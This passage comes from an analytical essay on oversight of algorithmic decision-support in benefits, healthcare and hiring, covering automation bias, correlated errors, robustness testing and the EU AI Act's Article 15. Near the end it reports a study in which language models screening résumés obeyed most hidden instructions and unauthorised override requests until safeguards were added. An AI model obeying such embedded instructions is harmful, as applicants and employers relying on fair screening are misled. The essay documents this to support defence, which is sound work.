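His remedy allows for such cases by requiring an agency to justify using an algorithm at all and to provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would then have to review and approve the plan before the agency could adopt the tool. Walter (2023) similarly recommends relying on human monitors only when they have been proven to prevent harm in the case at hand.

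While an agency gathers the required proof, people continue to suffer from the old method's mistakes. Few agencies could run a trial with 100,000 people, but an agency that can't test its reviewers at all has little basis for claiming that they make a weak model safe.

### Designing better review

One way to protect reviewers' independence is to hide the model's output until they have made a first judgement. Chanda's doctors worked this way, and their catch rate was still only 34%. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues) compared the two orders directly, using 70 American doctors and a customised version of GPT-4. Doctors who saw the AI's analysis first scored 85%, those who answered first scored 82%, and those using only conventional resources scored 75%. The difference between the two orders could be chance, and the trial was too small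 to detect a gap of less than about ten points.

The doctors who answered first had to paste their answers into the system, which influenced the AI. In a sample of cases, the AI's list included all of the doctor's initial diagnoses 48% of the time, compared with 3% when the AI answered first. An agency that wants two independent opinions has to hide the caseworker's answer from the model as well as the model's answer from the caseworker.

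Recording a caseworker's judgement before they see the model's output is useful even if it does not improve decisions. Once the correct answer is known, the agency can see whether the output led the caseworker to correct a mistake or to make one. But having caseworkers first decide every claim themselves uses up much of the time the model was supposed to save.

Requiring a written reason only from reviewers who overrule the model can discourage them from correcting its errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 participants checked suggestions labelled as coming from AI. They corrected fewer wrong suggestions when a correction took extra effort. A caseworker with a long queue may likewise accept a doubtful score to avoid filling in a form. Asking for a short reason that cites a fact from the file, whether or not the reviewer agrees with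 the model, would at least remove this incentive to agree.

Having the model explain itself does not reliably help reviewers catch its errors. In an experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, cited in *AI Consilium*, biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not eliminate the effect.

Warnings about particular cases look more promising. In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) gave six cases to 72 doctors trained in using AI, along with ChatGPT-5.1's recommendations, three of which contained planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy on a benchmark and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other kinds of language model. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than those who saw only the recommendations.

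The traffic light is a second error detector that directs the doctor's attention to the cases that most need it. It will fail if the other models make the same mistakes as ChatGPT. For a benefits agency, a comparison with payroll records would probably be a better warning than a second model trained on the same files.

None of these designs shows an agency how well its own staff catch the model's errors. Asking staff how much they trust its recommendations does not help much either. In *Clinicians’ Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a small study mainly of nurses, participants reported less trust in incorrect recommendations but still accepted half of them.

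The imaginary agency could measure how often caseworkers catch errors by planting known ones in their routine work. Airports do something similar when they project images of fake weapons onto baggage X-rays to test screeners. If the agency planted 200 wrong scores a year and caseworkers caught 120, it could estimate the catch rate at 60%, give or take about seven points. The 200 errors would be enough to judge the review process, but 20 caseworkers would see only ten each, too few to judge an individual. The agency would have to intercept every planted error before it affected a claimant. It would also have to make the errors realistic, since obvious ones would inflate the estimate.

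Limiting caseload is the most expensive option. Green says in a 2025 University of Michigan article by Hindi that people who oversee algorithms are often "on a tight schedule" with many cases to review. Ten caseworkers sharing the agency's 400 daily claims have 12 minutes for each in an eight-hour day. The agency would need 17 caseworkers to give every claim 20 minutes. Extra time allows careful checking, but the doctors in Pakistan had an average of 12.5 minutes per patient and still followed bad advice.

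### Minutes instead of seconds

A driver who has to take over from an automated car has less time to catch an error than a reviewer does. The Uber car had been driving itself for just under 20 minutes when it alerted its driver, 0.2 seconds before it hit the pedestrian, according to The Parliament Magazine. Nobody can look up, understand a scene and brake in that time. Even with a longer warning, a driver who has had nothing to do for 20 minutes may have stopped paying attention.

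A caseworker has to open each file and enter a decision, so their attention won't necessarily lapse the way a driver's can. Unlike a driver travelling at 15 m/s, they can also phone the claimant, ask a colleague or put the file aside until a document arrives.

An attentive driver can see that the road is blocked even if the car's software fails to detect it, but a caseworker may have only the records that produced the wrong score. The driver also finds out almost immediately whether braking was right, while a caseworker who wrongly refuses a claim may never hear about the mistake and so has little chance to learn from it.

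Extra time helps reviewers most when they can check evidence that the model did not use, as HMRC's staff did when they looked up payroll records in the pilot.

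## How one error affects many people

A caseworker who misreads a letter gets one claim wrong, but a mistake in the model that scores every claim can lead to errors in thousands. A shared error is one that affects many cases because they pass through the same model, data or rule. The argument for lighter requirements depends on the errors reviewers miss being few and scattered, and an agency can't tell from its average error rate whether they are.

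### What an average error rate hides

The benefits agency could get 5% of its 100,000 yearly scores wrong in different ways. It could produce 20 wrong scores every working day, or it could make no mistakes until a data feed breaks and then get all 400 daily scores wrong for twelve and a half days. The yearly error rate is the same, but only the second case is likely to overwhelm the agency's appeals office.

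A standard formula shows how much difference this makes. Let *n* be the number of cases, *p* the probability that any one of them is wrong, and *ρ* the correlation between the errors in any two cases. It is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if the two cases are always right or wrong together. Then

variance of the number of wrong cases = *n* · *p* · (1 − *p*) · [1 + (*n* − 1) · *ρ*]

This follows from counting each case as 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Each case then has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), and any two cases have a covariance of *ρ* · *p*(1 − *p*). The variance of the total is the sum of *n* variances and *n*(*n* − 1) covariances. With 100,000 claims there are almost ten billion covariances, so even a tiny correlation can make them add up to more than the variances.

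Every row below has a mean of 5,000 wrong scores. The standard deviation, the square root of the variance, measures how far the total in a typical year is from that mean.

| Correlation *ρ* | If one claim is wrong, chance that another is too | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5% | 69 |
| 0.001 | 5.1% | 693 |
| 0.01 | 6% | 2,180 |
| 0.1 | 14.5% | 6,892 |

If errors are independent, a year with 7,000 wrong scores is practically impossible, because it lies 29 standard deviations above the mean. At a correlation of only 0.01, the same total is less than one standard deviation above the mean and would not be unusual. Independent errors also average out as the number of claims grows, but at this correlation the standard deviation stays at about 44% of the mean however many claims the agency handles.

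The formula assumes that every pair of claims is linked equally, but a real fault links some claims closely, such as those processed in the same week, and others not at all. It also reveals little about a fault that is always present. If a model gets the same kind of claimant wrong every year, the total number of errors may stay at 5,000, and only a breakdown by group will show that they fall on the same people.

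An error can spread because one institution applies a model to everyone it deals with, or because several institutions use the same model or data. It can also cause one institution after another to turn the same person away.

### A health-risk model that predicted cost

US health systems use commercial risk scores to choose patients for programmes that give extra help to people with complex needs. Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues studied one widely used model in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019). According to Chicago Booth's *How Some Experiments Use Emails to Control for Systemic Bias*, the model automatically identified patients at or above the 97th percentile of risk for enrolment and flagged those from the 55th to the 96th for possible enrolment, depending on their doctors' input.

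The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black and 43,539 white patients with their health records. Scientific American's *Racial Bias Found in a Major Health Care Risk Algorithm* reports that, among patients with very high scores, Black patients had 26.3% more chronic illnesses than white patients. Black patients made up 17.7% of those selected for extra help, and the researchers calculated that removing the disparity would raise their share to 46.5%. In a programme with 1,000 places, 288 would then go to different people.

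The developer had trained the model to predict the cost of a patient's care, as a stand-in for how much care the patient needed. But Black patients had less access to care, so the health system spent less on them than on white patients with the same needs. Healthcare Dive puts the difference at an average of $1,801 a year before patients entered such programmes. Patients whose care had cost little therefore received low risk scores, even if they were seriously ill.

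Every component worked as designed. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* points out that the model predicted costs equally well for Black and white patients. An audit that compared the model's predictions with actual bills would therefore have found nothing wrong. The fault was the choice of training target, the error was a score that understated a patient's needs, and the failure was that a sick person missed out on extra help. Doctors' input gave limited protection because it applied only to patients the model had already flagged.

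*AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* emphasises that the study was limited to one model at one academic medical centre. However, the developer repeated the analysis on nearly 3.7 million insured patients across the country and found that Black patients had 48,772 more chronic conditions than white patients, according to Becker's Hospital Review. This result confirmed that the problem was not confined to one hospital.

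### When competitors use the same model

Algorithmic monoculture occurs when many decision-makers rely on the same algorithm. The term comes from farming, where a single pathogen can destroy a region's harvest if every field contains the same crop. Similarly, a sudden shock such as a recession can make every lender's credit model wrong at once. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) proved that monoculture can do harm even without a shock, and even if the shared algorithm is more accurate than the methods it replaces.

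In their model, two firms take turns, in random order, hiring the highest-ranked remaining candidate on their lists. An invented example shows how the loss arises. Three candidates are worth 10, 2 and 0 to an employer, and a ranking lists them either in the right order or in reverse. Each firm's own recruiters get the order right 70% of the time, independently of the other firm. A shared algorithm gets it right 80% of the time.

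If both firms use the algorithm, they hire candidates worth a combined 12 when it is right and 2 when it is wrong, for an average of 10. If both use their own recruiters, the average is 10.26, because the best candidate goes unhired only when both sets of recruiters are wrong. That happens 9% of the time, while the algorithm is wrong 20% of the time. Yet each firm does better by choosing the algorithm, whatever the other does, so both adopt it and end up worse off than if both had used their own recruiters.

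The loss in this example is only about 2.5%. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) puts an upper limit on such losses in a related model of hiring, and concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare there. But particular people can still lose a lot when the average quality of hires falls only slightly.

### The same person rejected everywhere

*Ecosystem-level Analysis of Deployed Machine Learning Reveals Homogeneous Outcomes* (Toups, Bommasani and colleagues, 2023) gives an example with ten good candidates and three companies, each of which wrongly rejects two candidates. If all three reject the same two people, those two get no job offers. If no two companies reject the same person, everyone gets at least two offers. Each company's error rate is 20% in both cases.

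The researchers then examined commercial systems for recognising speech, facial expressions and the sentiment of text, from companies such as Google, Microsoft and Amazon. On one set of spoken digits, the three systems failed on 21.7%, 25.9% and 47.2% of the recordings. If their errors had been independent, all three would have failed on about 2.7% of the recordings, but all three failed on 12.9%.

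Improving one system rarely helped the people whom all the others failed. On average, only 10% of the cases a system newly corrected were ones both its competitors got wrong, although such cases made up 27% of those it could have corrected. In one update, Amazon's sentiment system corrected 303 cases, but at least one competitor had already got each of them right.

The best evidence from real hiring comes from pymetrics, a company that scored job applicants on how they played online games. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (Bommasani, Bana and colleagues, 2026) analysed its recommendations on about 4.2 million applications by 3.4 million people to 156 employers. Applicants pymetrics did not recommend were unlikely to get any human attention. The games were largely the same for every job, and pymetrics reused an applicant's results for 330 days.

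Among people who applied to ten positions, 4% received no recommendation. That was more than the researchers would expect if the decisions were independent, and the share was higher than expected however many positions people applied to. For comparison, the researchers reanalysed an earlier experiment in which economists sent about 83,000 invented applications to 108 large US companies. In that experiment, the share of applicants rejected by every company they applied to was what independent decisions would produce.

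The researchers also had pymetrics run 939 applicants through 495 of its models, and every applicant got a recommendation from at least 52. Because people don't apply for 495 jobs, the researchers then simulated more realistic applications. Applicants needed to apply for 25 jobs to bring the chance of being rejected from all of them below 0.1%, compared with 10 if decisions were independent.

Someone who is rejected everywhere has not necessarily been rejected by mistake. The study did not measure whether the games predict good work, so some of the people pymetrics repeatedly turned down may have been unsuitable. People also make the same mistakes as one another. Toups and colleagues compared models with dermatologists and found that the doctors' successes and failures overlapped more than the models' did, although only the models agreed more closely on images of darker skin than on images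 of lighter skin.

Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, raise a more basic objection. If 90 firms each hire one of 100 candidates, ten people end up without a job whether the firms use one algorithm or 90. Monoculture only changes who those ten are, and it is not clear that it makes a whole racial group more likely to be excluded.

This argument is convincing for jobs, and it would also apply to places in a health programme with a fixed budget. It does not apply when an eligible claimant is refused a benefit, because nobody else receives the payment instead. Similarly, if three hospitals use the same model and it misses a patient's tumour, second and third opinions from those hospitals do not help the patient, and no other patient gains.

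### Different language models, similar mistakes

Large language models from different companies often make the same mistakes, so buying from different vendors may not avoid monoculture. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. In one set of multiple-choice questions, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% for random guessing. More accurate models made more similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

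Kim and colleagues also simulated 20 firms that each interviewed the top quarter of applicants. When each firm ranked the applicants with a randomly chosen language model, about 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere. If the firms had ranked applicants at random, about 0.3% would have gotten no interview. Part of that gap is desirable, because some applicants were a poor fit for the job.

Three studies from 2026 found similar overlap in other tasks:

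- In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), the forecasting errors of three companies' models had an average correlation of 0.77. Among human forecasters, the figure is typically 0.1 to 0.3.
- On questions about Colombian law, models that were wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time, according to *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026). A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, and the best single model on 90.5%.
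- Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, asked nine models from seven families how pairs of sentences were logically related. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 pairs, where independent errors would have produced less than one such case.

Kohli measures the overlap by calculating how many independent voters the nine models are equivalent to. The formula divides the number of models by a term like the one in the variance formula, which is 1 plus the average correlation times the number of other models. With an average correlation of 0.391, the nine models are equivalent to 9 ÷ (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent voters. Adding more models with the same average correlation could never raise that number above about 2.6.

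These tests used older models such as GPT-4o, and newer models make fewer mistakes. But if the pattern Kim and colleagues found continues, the mistakes newer models still make will overlap more.

### Fleets also share software

Autonomous machines can also share errors. In June 2026 Waymo recalled more than 3,800 driverless taxis after at least 13 incidents in which cars drove into highway construction zones, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis* (2026). NHTSA said that every recalled vehicle had the fault, as ABC7 Los Angeles' *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026) reports. The number of cases that pass through the same software therefore doesn't alone distinguish vehicles from decision-support models. But as with Tesla's cameras and glare, the harm from vehicles usually builds up one car at a time rather than affecting a whole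 batch at once.

The larger difference is how easily someone can recognise the failure. Thirteen cars in construction zones were enough for a recall of nearly the whole fleet, because anyone could see they should not have been there. Thirteen wrongly refused claims among thousands of refusals would attract no attention, and even thousands might not if each claimant assumed the refusal was correct. In the health-risk case, a patient who was never offered extra help might not have known the programme existed. Researchers needed access to both scores and medical records to find the pattern.

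### Is a shared error easier to fix?

Defenders of shared models can reply that one fault needs only one repair. An agency whose 500 caseworkers each have their own bad habits must find and correct them one by one. But if a single line of code causes 2,000 of the agency's 5,000 yearly errors, changing that line removes all 2,000.

Hedden and Raghavan add that bias may be easier to detect when every result depends on one algorithm. The pymetrics study supports them, since nobody could ask 495 recruiters to reassess 939 applicants and expect consistent answers. The health-risk case also supports them, because the developer could check the researchers' finding on millions of patients. Obermeyer and colleagues later produced a corrected model that was fairer and more accurate. Retraining thousands of doctors with the same bias would have been much harder.

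An agency can't repair a model until someone finds the fault. Suppose a fault causes 100 wrong decisions each working day. It affects 500 people if the agency finds it in a week, and 25,000 if finding it takes a year. Repairing the model also doesn't help the people already harmed, who may need a mass repayment scheme.

One repair is not always enough. On 30 November 2026, Rivers (2026) reported in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that Waymo had recalled all 4,488 of its vehicles, partly because cars had entered closed freeway lanes. This came five months after the recall over construction zones. Either the earlier repair was incomplete or the software had met kinds of closures that the repair did not cover.

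### Limiting how far an error spreads

The simplest protection is a staged rollout, in which an agency applies a new model to a small share of cases and expands only if the results are good. The imaginary agency might start with a random 1% of claims for a month of 20 working days, then move to 10%, 50% and then all of them. If a coding mistake makes 30% of the scores wrong, the first month would produce about 24 wrong scores, compared with 2,400 if the agency had used the model on every claim from the start.

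A small first stage can't reveal a subtle fault. If the error rate rises from 5% to 8%, the 80 claims in the first month will contain two or three extra errors, which could easily be chance. The 800 claims in the second month will contain about 24 extra, which is hard to dismiss as chance. Each stage also has to last long enough for people to find errors. If claimants usually take three months to appeal, a one-month stage will reveal few errors unless staff check a sample of decisions themselves. The agency also must not change the data between stages, as happened between HMRC's pilot and full rollout.

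Vendors can stage their releases too. A company that supplies 50 agencies could update two or three first, and warn all 50 when one agency finds a fault.

An agency can limit how many harmful decisions take effect in a day, which helps with failures that a staged rollout does not protect against, such as a data feed that breaks two years later. Suppose the imaginary agency normally refuses 40 of its 400 daily claims. If refusals are independent, the standard deviation is 6, so the agency would very rarely reach a limit of 60. If a broken feed causes the model to recommend refusing 200 claims, 60 refusals go out and the other 140 wait while staff investigate. In practice, refusals vary more than this from day to day, so the agency should base the limit on its own records. A limit set too low would delay correct decisions, and staff might start to raise it without investigating.

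The agency could also use a second model to check the first, but this helps only if the two make different mistakes. The formula in Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, gives the probability that both are wrong:

*p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ* · √[*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) · *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)]

Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two models' error rates, and *ρ* is the correlation between their errors on the same claim. Suppose one model is wrong on 5% of yes-or-no claims and the other on 10%. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.5% of claims, or 500 out of 100,000. At a correlation of 0.3, both are wrong on about 2,460. The models give the same answer on all of those claims, so comparing their answers does not reveal the errors.

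Choosing the second model from a different family may do little to reduce shared errors. In one of Gorbett and colleagues' tests, it cut the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false statements that both models accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. In another, that share rose slightly. A more accurate second model may therefore be better than a merely different one, though neither replaces a check against separate records.

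These measures might not have caught the health-risk model's error, which occurred at a steady rate from the beginning. Catching this kind of error requires reporting results by group, using a measure of what the institution cares about, which here was how ill the selected patients were.

Combined results can hide disparities in individual positions. Across all its positions, pymetrics recommended 52.5% of Black applicants and 58.3% of white applicants, a ratio of 0.90. US regulators generally treat a ratio below 0.8 as evidence of adverse impact. When Bommasani and colleagues examined each position separately, they found a statistically significant ratio below 0.8 for Black applicants in 10.6% of positions. Those positions received about a quarter of all applications from Black applicants.

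An agency should also group cases by data source, office and type of claim, because a shared error often depends on the data rather than on a legally protected characteristic. Small groups give unreliable figures, and data on race may be incomplete. About 60% of pymetrics applicants, for example, either declined to state their race or had no chance to state it. An agency that finds no disparity in such data may have too few cases to detect one.

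## What a decision-support model must withstand, and how that is tested

Many shared errors start with a change outside the model, such as a new form, a late data file or a recession. Once an agency has listed what could change, it can simulate some of those changes before it relies on a model, much as a car maker disconnects a lidar on a test track.

| Disturbance | Example at the imaginary benefits agency | Counterpart in driving |
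|---|---|---|
| Missing or stale records | An employer reports payroll data two months late, so a claimant who lost her job still appears to be earning | A dead sensor or an old map |
| Changed coding | A hospital starts entering 0 for "not recorded" as well as for "none" | Rare, because the manufacturer controls its own sensors |
| Distribution shift | A factory closes and thousands of people claim for the first time | Snow, for a car whose builders trained it in a dry city |
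| Irrelevant wording | A claimant describes the same illness in a more anxious tone | Partial: a pedestrian's clothes should not affect braking |
| People adapting to the model | Claimants learn that round rent figures trigger a check, and stop rounding | Pedestrians learn that driverless cars stop, and step out in front of them |
| Feedback from the model's outputs | Staff find fraud where the model sends them, and the next model learns from those cases | Weak: braking at a red light does not change what red means |
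| Deliberate manipulation | An applicant hides instructions to the model in an uploaded letter | Someone alters a road sign |

Changes in coding are a particular problem for decision-support models because their data usually come from other institutions, which change how they keep records for their own reasons. In October 2015, for example, US hospitals moved to a new system of diagnosis codes, which increased the number of codes from about 14,000 to about 68,000. A model trained on the old codes needed a translation between the two systems, and many old codes had no exact equivalent.

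Feedback is hard to detect because the model's decisions shape the records used to check it. Suppose the agency has two districts of equal size, and 5% of claims are fraudulent in each. The model sends 800 of its 1,000 investigations to the north and 200 to the south, so investigators find 40 frauds in the north and 10 in the south. A new model that learns from those totals will treat the north as four times as risky and keep sending most investigators there. If the agency tests the new model on the same records, it will appear to work. If someone thinks to divide the frauds by the number of investigations, the rate is 5% in both districts and the distortion disappears.

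Some loss of accuracy is unavoidable. In *Algorithmic Robustness*, Jensen, LaMacchia and colleagues (2023) treat robustness as a matter of degree, because a change can make a task harder even for an ideal system. A missing payslip leaves even an experienced caseworker less certain, so a fair test compares the model with caseworkers who have the same incomplete file. Jensen and colleagues also note that the accuracy of machine-learning systems can collapse with little warning, so a model that copes with 5% of records missing may not cope with 20%.

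### A sepsis model in other hospitals

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection that needs fast treatment. Hundreds of US hospitals used a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records, to warn doctors of sepsis. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

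Epic had reported an AUC between 0.76 and 0.83 for its sepsis model, but researchers measured 0.63, where 0.5 is no better than chance. At the alert threshold they examined, the model missed 67% of the patients with sepsis, despite raising alerts in 18% of all hospital stays. Only 12% of the patients it flagged had sepsis. Different definitions of sepsis probably explain part of the gap between the reported and measured AUCs, and Epic replied that hospitals need to tune the model before using it.

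The model had also undergone a severe distribution shift in spring 2020. Wong's team found that daily alerts at 24 hospitals rose by 43% as COVID-19 arrived, although the hospitals had 35% fewer patients. Michigan switched the alerts off. Lyons and colleagues later found that the model's AUC ranged from 0.55 to 0.73 across nine hospitals in a single network, so a test at one of them would not have reliably shown how well the model worked at the others.

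The medical news site STAT reported that Epic revised the model in 2022 and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. Local training helps with differences between hospitals. In 2024, Kamran and colleagues found that the original model performed well over a patient's whole stay, but its AUC fell to 0.62 when they used only predictions from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis. It did little better than chance before doctors had ordered a blood culture. Its predictions probably relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis, a problem that local training does not automatically fix. A hospital therefore has to test predictions made while a warning would still be useful.

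### Wording, tone and order

Older scoring models mostly used numbers and fixed categories, but language models also read free text, so the way someone writes can affect the result. *Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared five language models with ten physicians on whether each patient could manage at home, needed to see a clinician, and needed a test or referral. The researchers rewrote the patient descriptions to change or remove the patient's gender, or to make the tone more emotional or less certain, while trying to keep the medical facts the same. They used the majority view of three physicians on the original description as the right answer.

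GPT-4o was right on 91.7% of the original descriptions and the physicians on 90.5%. When the patient's tone became more emotional, accuracy fell by 10 percentage points for GPT-4o and by 16 for another model, Qwen2.5-32B.

Some rewrites may have slightly changed the medical picture, so the researchers repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same.

| | Average change in accuracy after rewriting, in percentage points |
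|---|---|
| Physicians | +0.8 |
| MedGemma-27B | −1.3 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | −3.5 |
| GPT-4o | −3.6 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | −13.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B | −14.2 |

This selection makes the physicians look better because it leaves out the cases where their majority answer changed, but it doesn't explain why some models lost so much accuracy. MedGemma-27B was the most stable model and also the least accurate on the original descriptions. Stability alone is easy to achieve, since a model that recommends hospital care for every patient never changes its answer.

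These are older models, and newer ones may be more consistent. It is also hard to predict whether a change in wording will lead a model to recommend more care or less. The models in this study tended to recommend unnecessary care, and rewriting the messages often made that worse. *The Medium is the Message* (2025), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, also added typing errors and extra spaces. Its altered messages made models about 7% to 9% more likely to tell patients to manage at home. An agency therefore can't correct for wording with one fixed adjustment.

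The format of the text can change too. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025), a collection of 800 clinical descriptions for this kind of test, includes cases rewritten as conversations between a simulated patient and doctor. A benefits agency makes a similar change when it replaces a paper form with a chatbot.

In hiring, a model's judgement can also depend on how the question is asked. Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four language models on 210 résumés for 14 jobs in *Can AI Judge You?*, asking for the judgement in six ways. When a model compared two résumés, their order significantly affected its choice. Numerical scores generally reflected differences in qualifications better than pass-or-fail answers did. An employer that needs comparisons could show the model each pair in both orders and refer the pairs on which its answer changes to a recruiter.

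Roy and colleagues found little or no bias from names, including Indian surnames associated with particular castes, but this may not hold for the next model. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) used pairs of résumés identical except for the name and found that racial bias changed direction between model generations. An employer that updates its model needs to repeat the test even if nothing else in its procedure has changed.

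Roy and colleagues also tested whether the models could be manipulated. Without safeguards, the models obeyed about 96% of the instructions hidden in résumés and about 65% of requests from staff who had no authority to override the screening rules. Clearly separating the résumé text from the instructions, and telling the model what each user was allowed to do, cut the first rate to below 6% and the second to 1%.

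A 6% success rate is more worrying for attacks than for typing errors, because applicants who find a trick that works can repeat it and tell others, whereas typing errors occur more or less at random.

### What EU law asks

EU law also separates accidents from attacks. Article 15 of the AI Act (online copy at artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires high-risk AI systems to reach an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to perform consistently throughout their lifecycle. Its robustness paragraph covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, including those that arise when the system interacts with people, while its cybersecurity paragraph covers unauthorised third parties who exploit the system's weaknesses. *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (Nolte, Rateike and Finck, 2025) connects this division to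 the one machine-learning researchers make between accidental changes and deliberate attacks.

Some of the disturbances fit neither paragraph neatly. A recruiter who tells the model to ignore a job requirement may be unauthorised but is hardly a third party. The model may also become less accurate when claimants stop rounding their rent, even though they are not attacking it and their answers contain no errors.

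The Act treats harm to rights, as well as physical danger, as a reason for robustness. According to Recital 75, also on artificialintelligenceact.eu, a lack of robustness could affect safety or fundamental rights, "for example due to erroneous decisions". A recital explains a law's purpose and is not binding by itself, but this one strongly suggests that robustness matters for a benefits model even though the model can't physically injure anyone.

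The law is much less clear about how robust a system has to be. Nolte and colleagues point out that the Act does not define robustness or explain how much a system's performance may vary before it stops being consistent. Providers must declare their system's accuracy in the instructions for use, but Nolte and colleagues also note that one overall figure can hide poor results for a particular group.

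The specific rule on feedback loops applies only to systems that continue to learn after release. The imaginary agency might instead use a fixed model all year and train a new one each January on the previous year's investigations. This would create the same feedback problem, but it is uncertain whether the rule would apply.

Article 15 applies more directly to a benefits model than to a driverless car, because the Act leaves cars largely to vehicle law. In 2026, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 amended the Act to treat machinery the same way. The European Commission must now add matching requirements for AI to the Machinery Regulation.

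The 2026 regulation also postponed the Act's requirements for high-risk systems:

- **2 December 2027** is the new date for the Act's listed high-risk uses, including welfare eligibility. The original date was 2 August 2026.
- **2 August 2028** is the date for AI in products that already need safety approval under other EU laws, such as many medical devices.
- **2 August 2030** is the deadline for systems intended for public authorities that were in use before the requirements began to apply.

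Other systems already in use are exempt from the requirements until their design changes significantly. A benefits agency that installs a model in mid-2027 and leaves it unchanged could therefore run it for three years before Article 15 applies.

### The missing robustness standard

Late technical standards were one of the main reasons for the delay, according to Recital 40 in *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*. In the process described in the European Commission's *General FAQ*, European standards bodies publish a standard, and the Commission checks that it matches the Act and, if it does, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A provider that follows a listed standard is then presumed to comply with the requirements the standard covers.

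Providers can already do this for quality management. The Commission listed the quality management standard in October 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert's *CEN-CENELEC standard on quality management system for EU AI Act regulatory purposes*. For cybersecurity, CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2026) is a draft, which the European standards bodies sent to their members for comment in May.

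Robustness is further behind. *AI trustworthiness framework*, a project page from the German standards body DIN, shows that work on a separate robustness standard began on 4 August 2026, and it lists no draft. An earlier plan covered robustness and accuracy together in Part 2 of the same series. DIN's title for Part 2 still names both, but its summary describes transparency, as does the title in *AI Act and Standardization* (2026), a list from Luxembourg's Portail Qualité. The committee appears to have separated robustness from accuracy. It has less than 16 months from the start of the project to December 2027 to write, circulate and approve the robustness standard, which the Commission then has to review.

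Providers can comply with Article 15 without a harmonised standard, but they then have to show that their tests are good enough. Spain's AI supervisor, AESIA, has published a non-binding guide for use until the standards arrive. The ISO/IEC 24029 series of international standards covers the robustness of neural networks, but following it does not bring the legal presumption of compliance that a harmonised standard would.

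A finished standard may still leave the hardest choices to providers. *Lost in Vagueness* (2025) argues that a robustness requirement has to state which aspect of performance should remain stable and which changes it should withstand. The planned standards aim to cover all sectors and are not yet that detailed. Some of this vagueness is reasonable because a committee can't set one acceptable error rate for both cancer screening and job applications. But if nobody else sets one either, a provider can choose a test that is easy to pass.

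Those choices affect people who are not on the committee. In November 2026, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to make the drafting of AI standards more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

*Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (Buscemi, Deckenbrunnen and colleagues, 2025) offers a practical starting point by matching Article 15 to specific checks. These include stress tests with extreme cases, monitoring for changes in the data, deliberately introducing faults under realistic conditions, and calibration, which means checking that the model's stated confidence matches its results. Of the claims to which a well-calibrated model assigns an 80% chance of being wrong, about 80% should turn out to be wrong.

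The imaginary agency could introduce faults into copies of 1,000 old claims for which it knows the correct decision. Testers could delete the payroll figures in one set of copies and replace them with figures from two months earlier in another. The second test may be more revealing, because a missing figure can trigger a warning but an old one looks normal. Neither test affects a real claimant, and the agency can repeat both whenever it updates the model.

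### What a test can prove

Extremely rare failures are almost impossible to measure by testing. ISO 26262's most demanding hardware target for cars is a failure rate below 10⁻⁸ per hour. If failures occur independently at a constant rate *λ*, the probability of seeing none in *T* hours is *e*^(−*λT*). For 95% confidence that the true rate is below *λ*, this probability must be no more than 5%:

*T* ≥ −ln(0.05) ÷ *λ* ≈ 3 ÷ 10⁻⁸ = 3 × 10⁸ hours

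A hundred cars driving day and night would need about 340 years to complete these 300 million hours, and would have to do it without a single failure. Strictly, a significant design change would mean starting again.

Wrong decisions about benefits are common enough to measure directly with a sample, which a car maker could not do for a one-in-100-million failure. Suppose experienced caseworkers carefully decide 1,000 randomly chosen claims again without seeing the model's scores, and their decisions show that 50 of the scores were wrong. The estimated error rate is 5%, plus or minus about 1.4 percentage points.

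But the result applies only to the kinds of claims and the period that the agency sampled. A sample from March does not show how the model will perform when a data feed breaks in June, or when new claimants arrive after a factory closes. The result also depends on the experienced caseworkers being right. If they follow the same mistaken rule as the people who labelled the training data, they will approve the model's errors.

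Error rates are also hard to estimate for small groups. If only 20 of the 1,000 claimants are refugees and the model is wrong about one of them, the observed error rate for refugees is 5%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from almost 0% to 25%. The agency would need to sample extra claims from refugees to estimate the rate more precisely.

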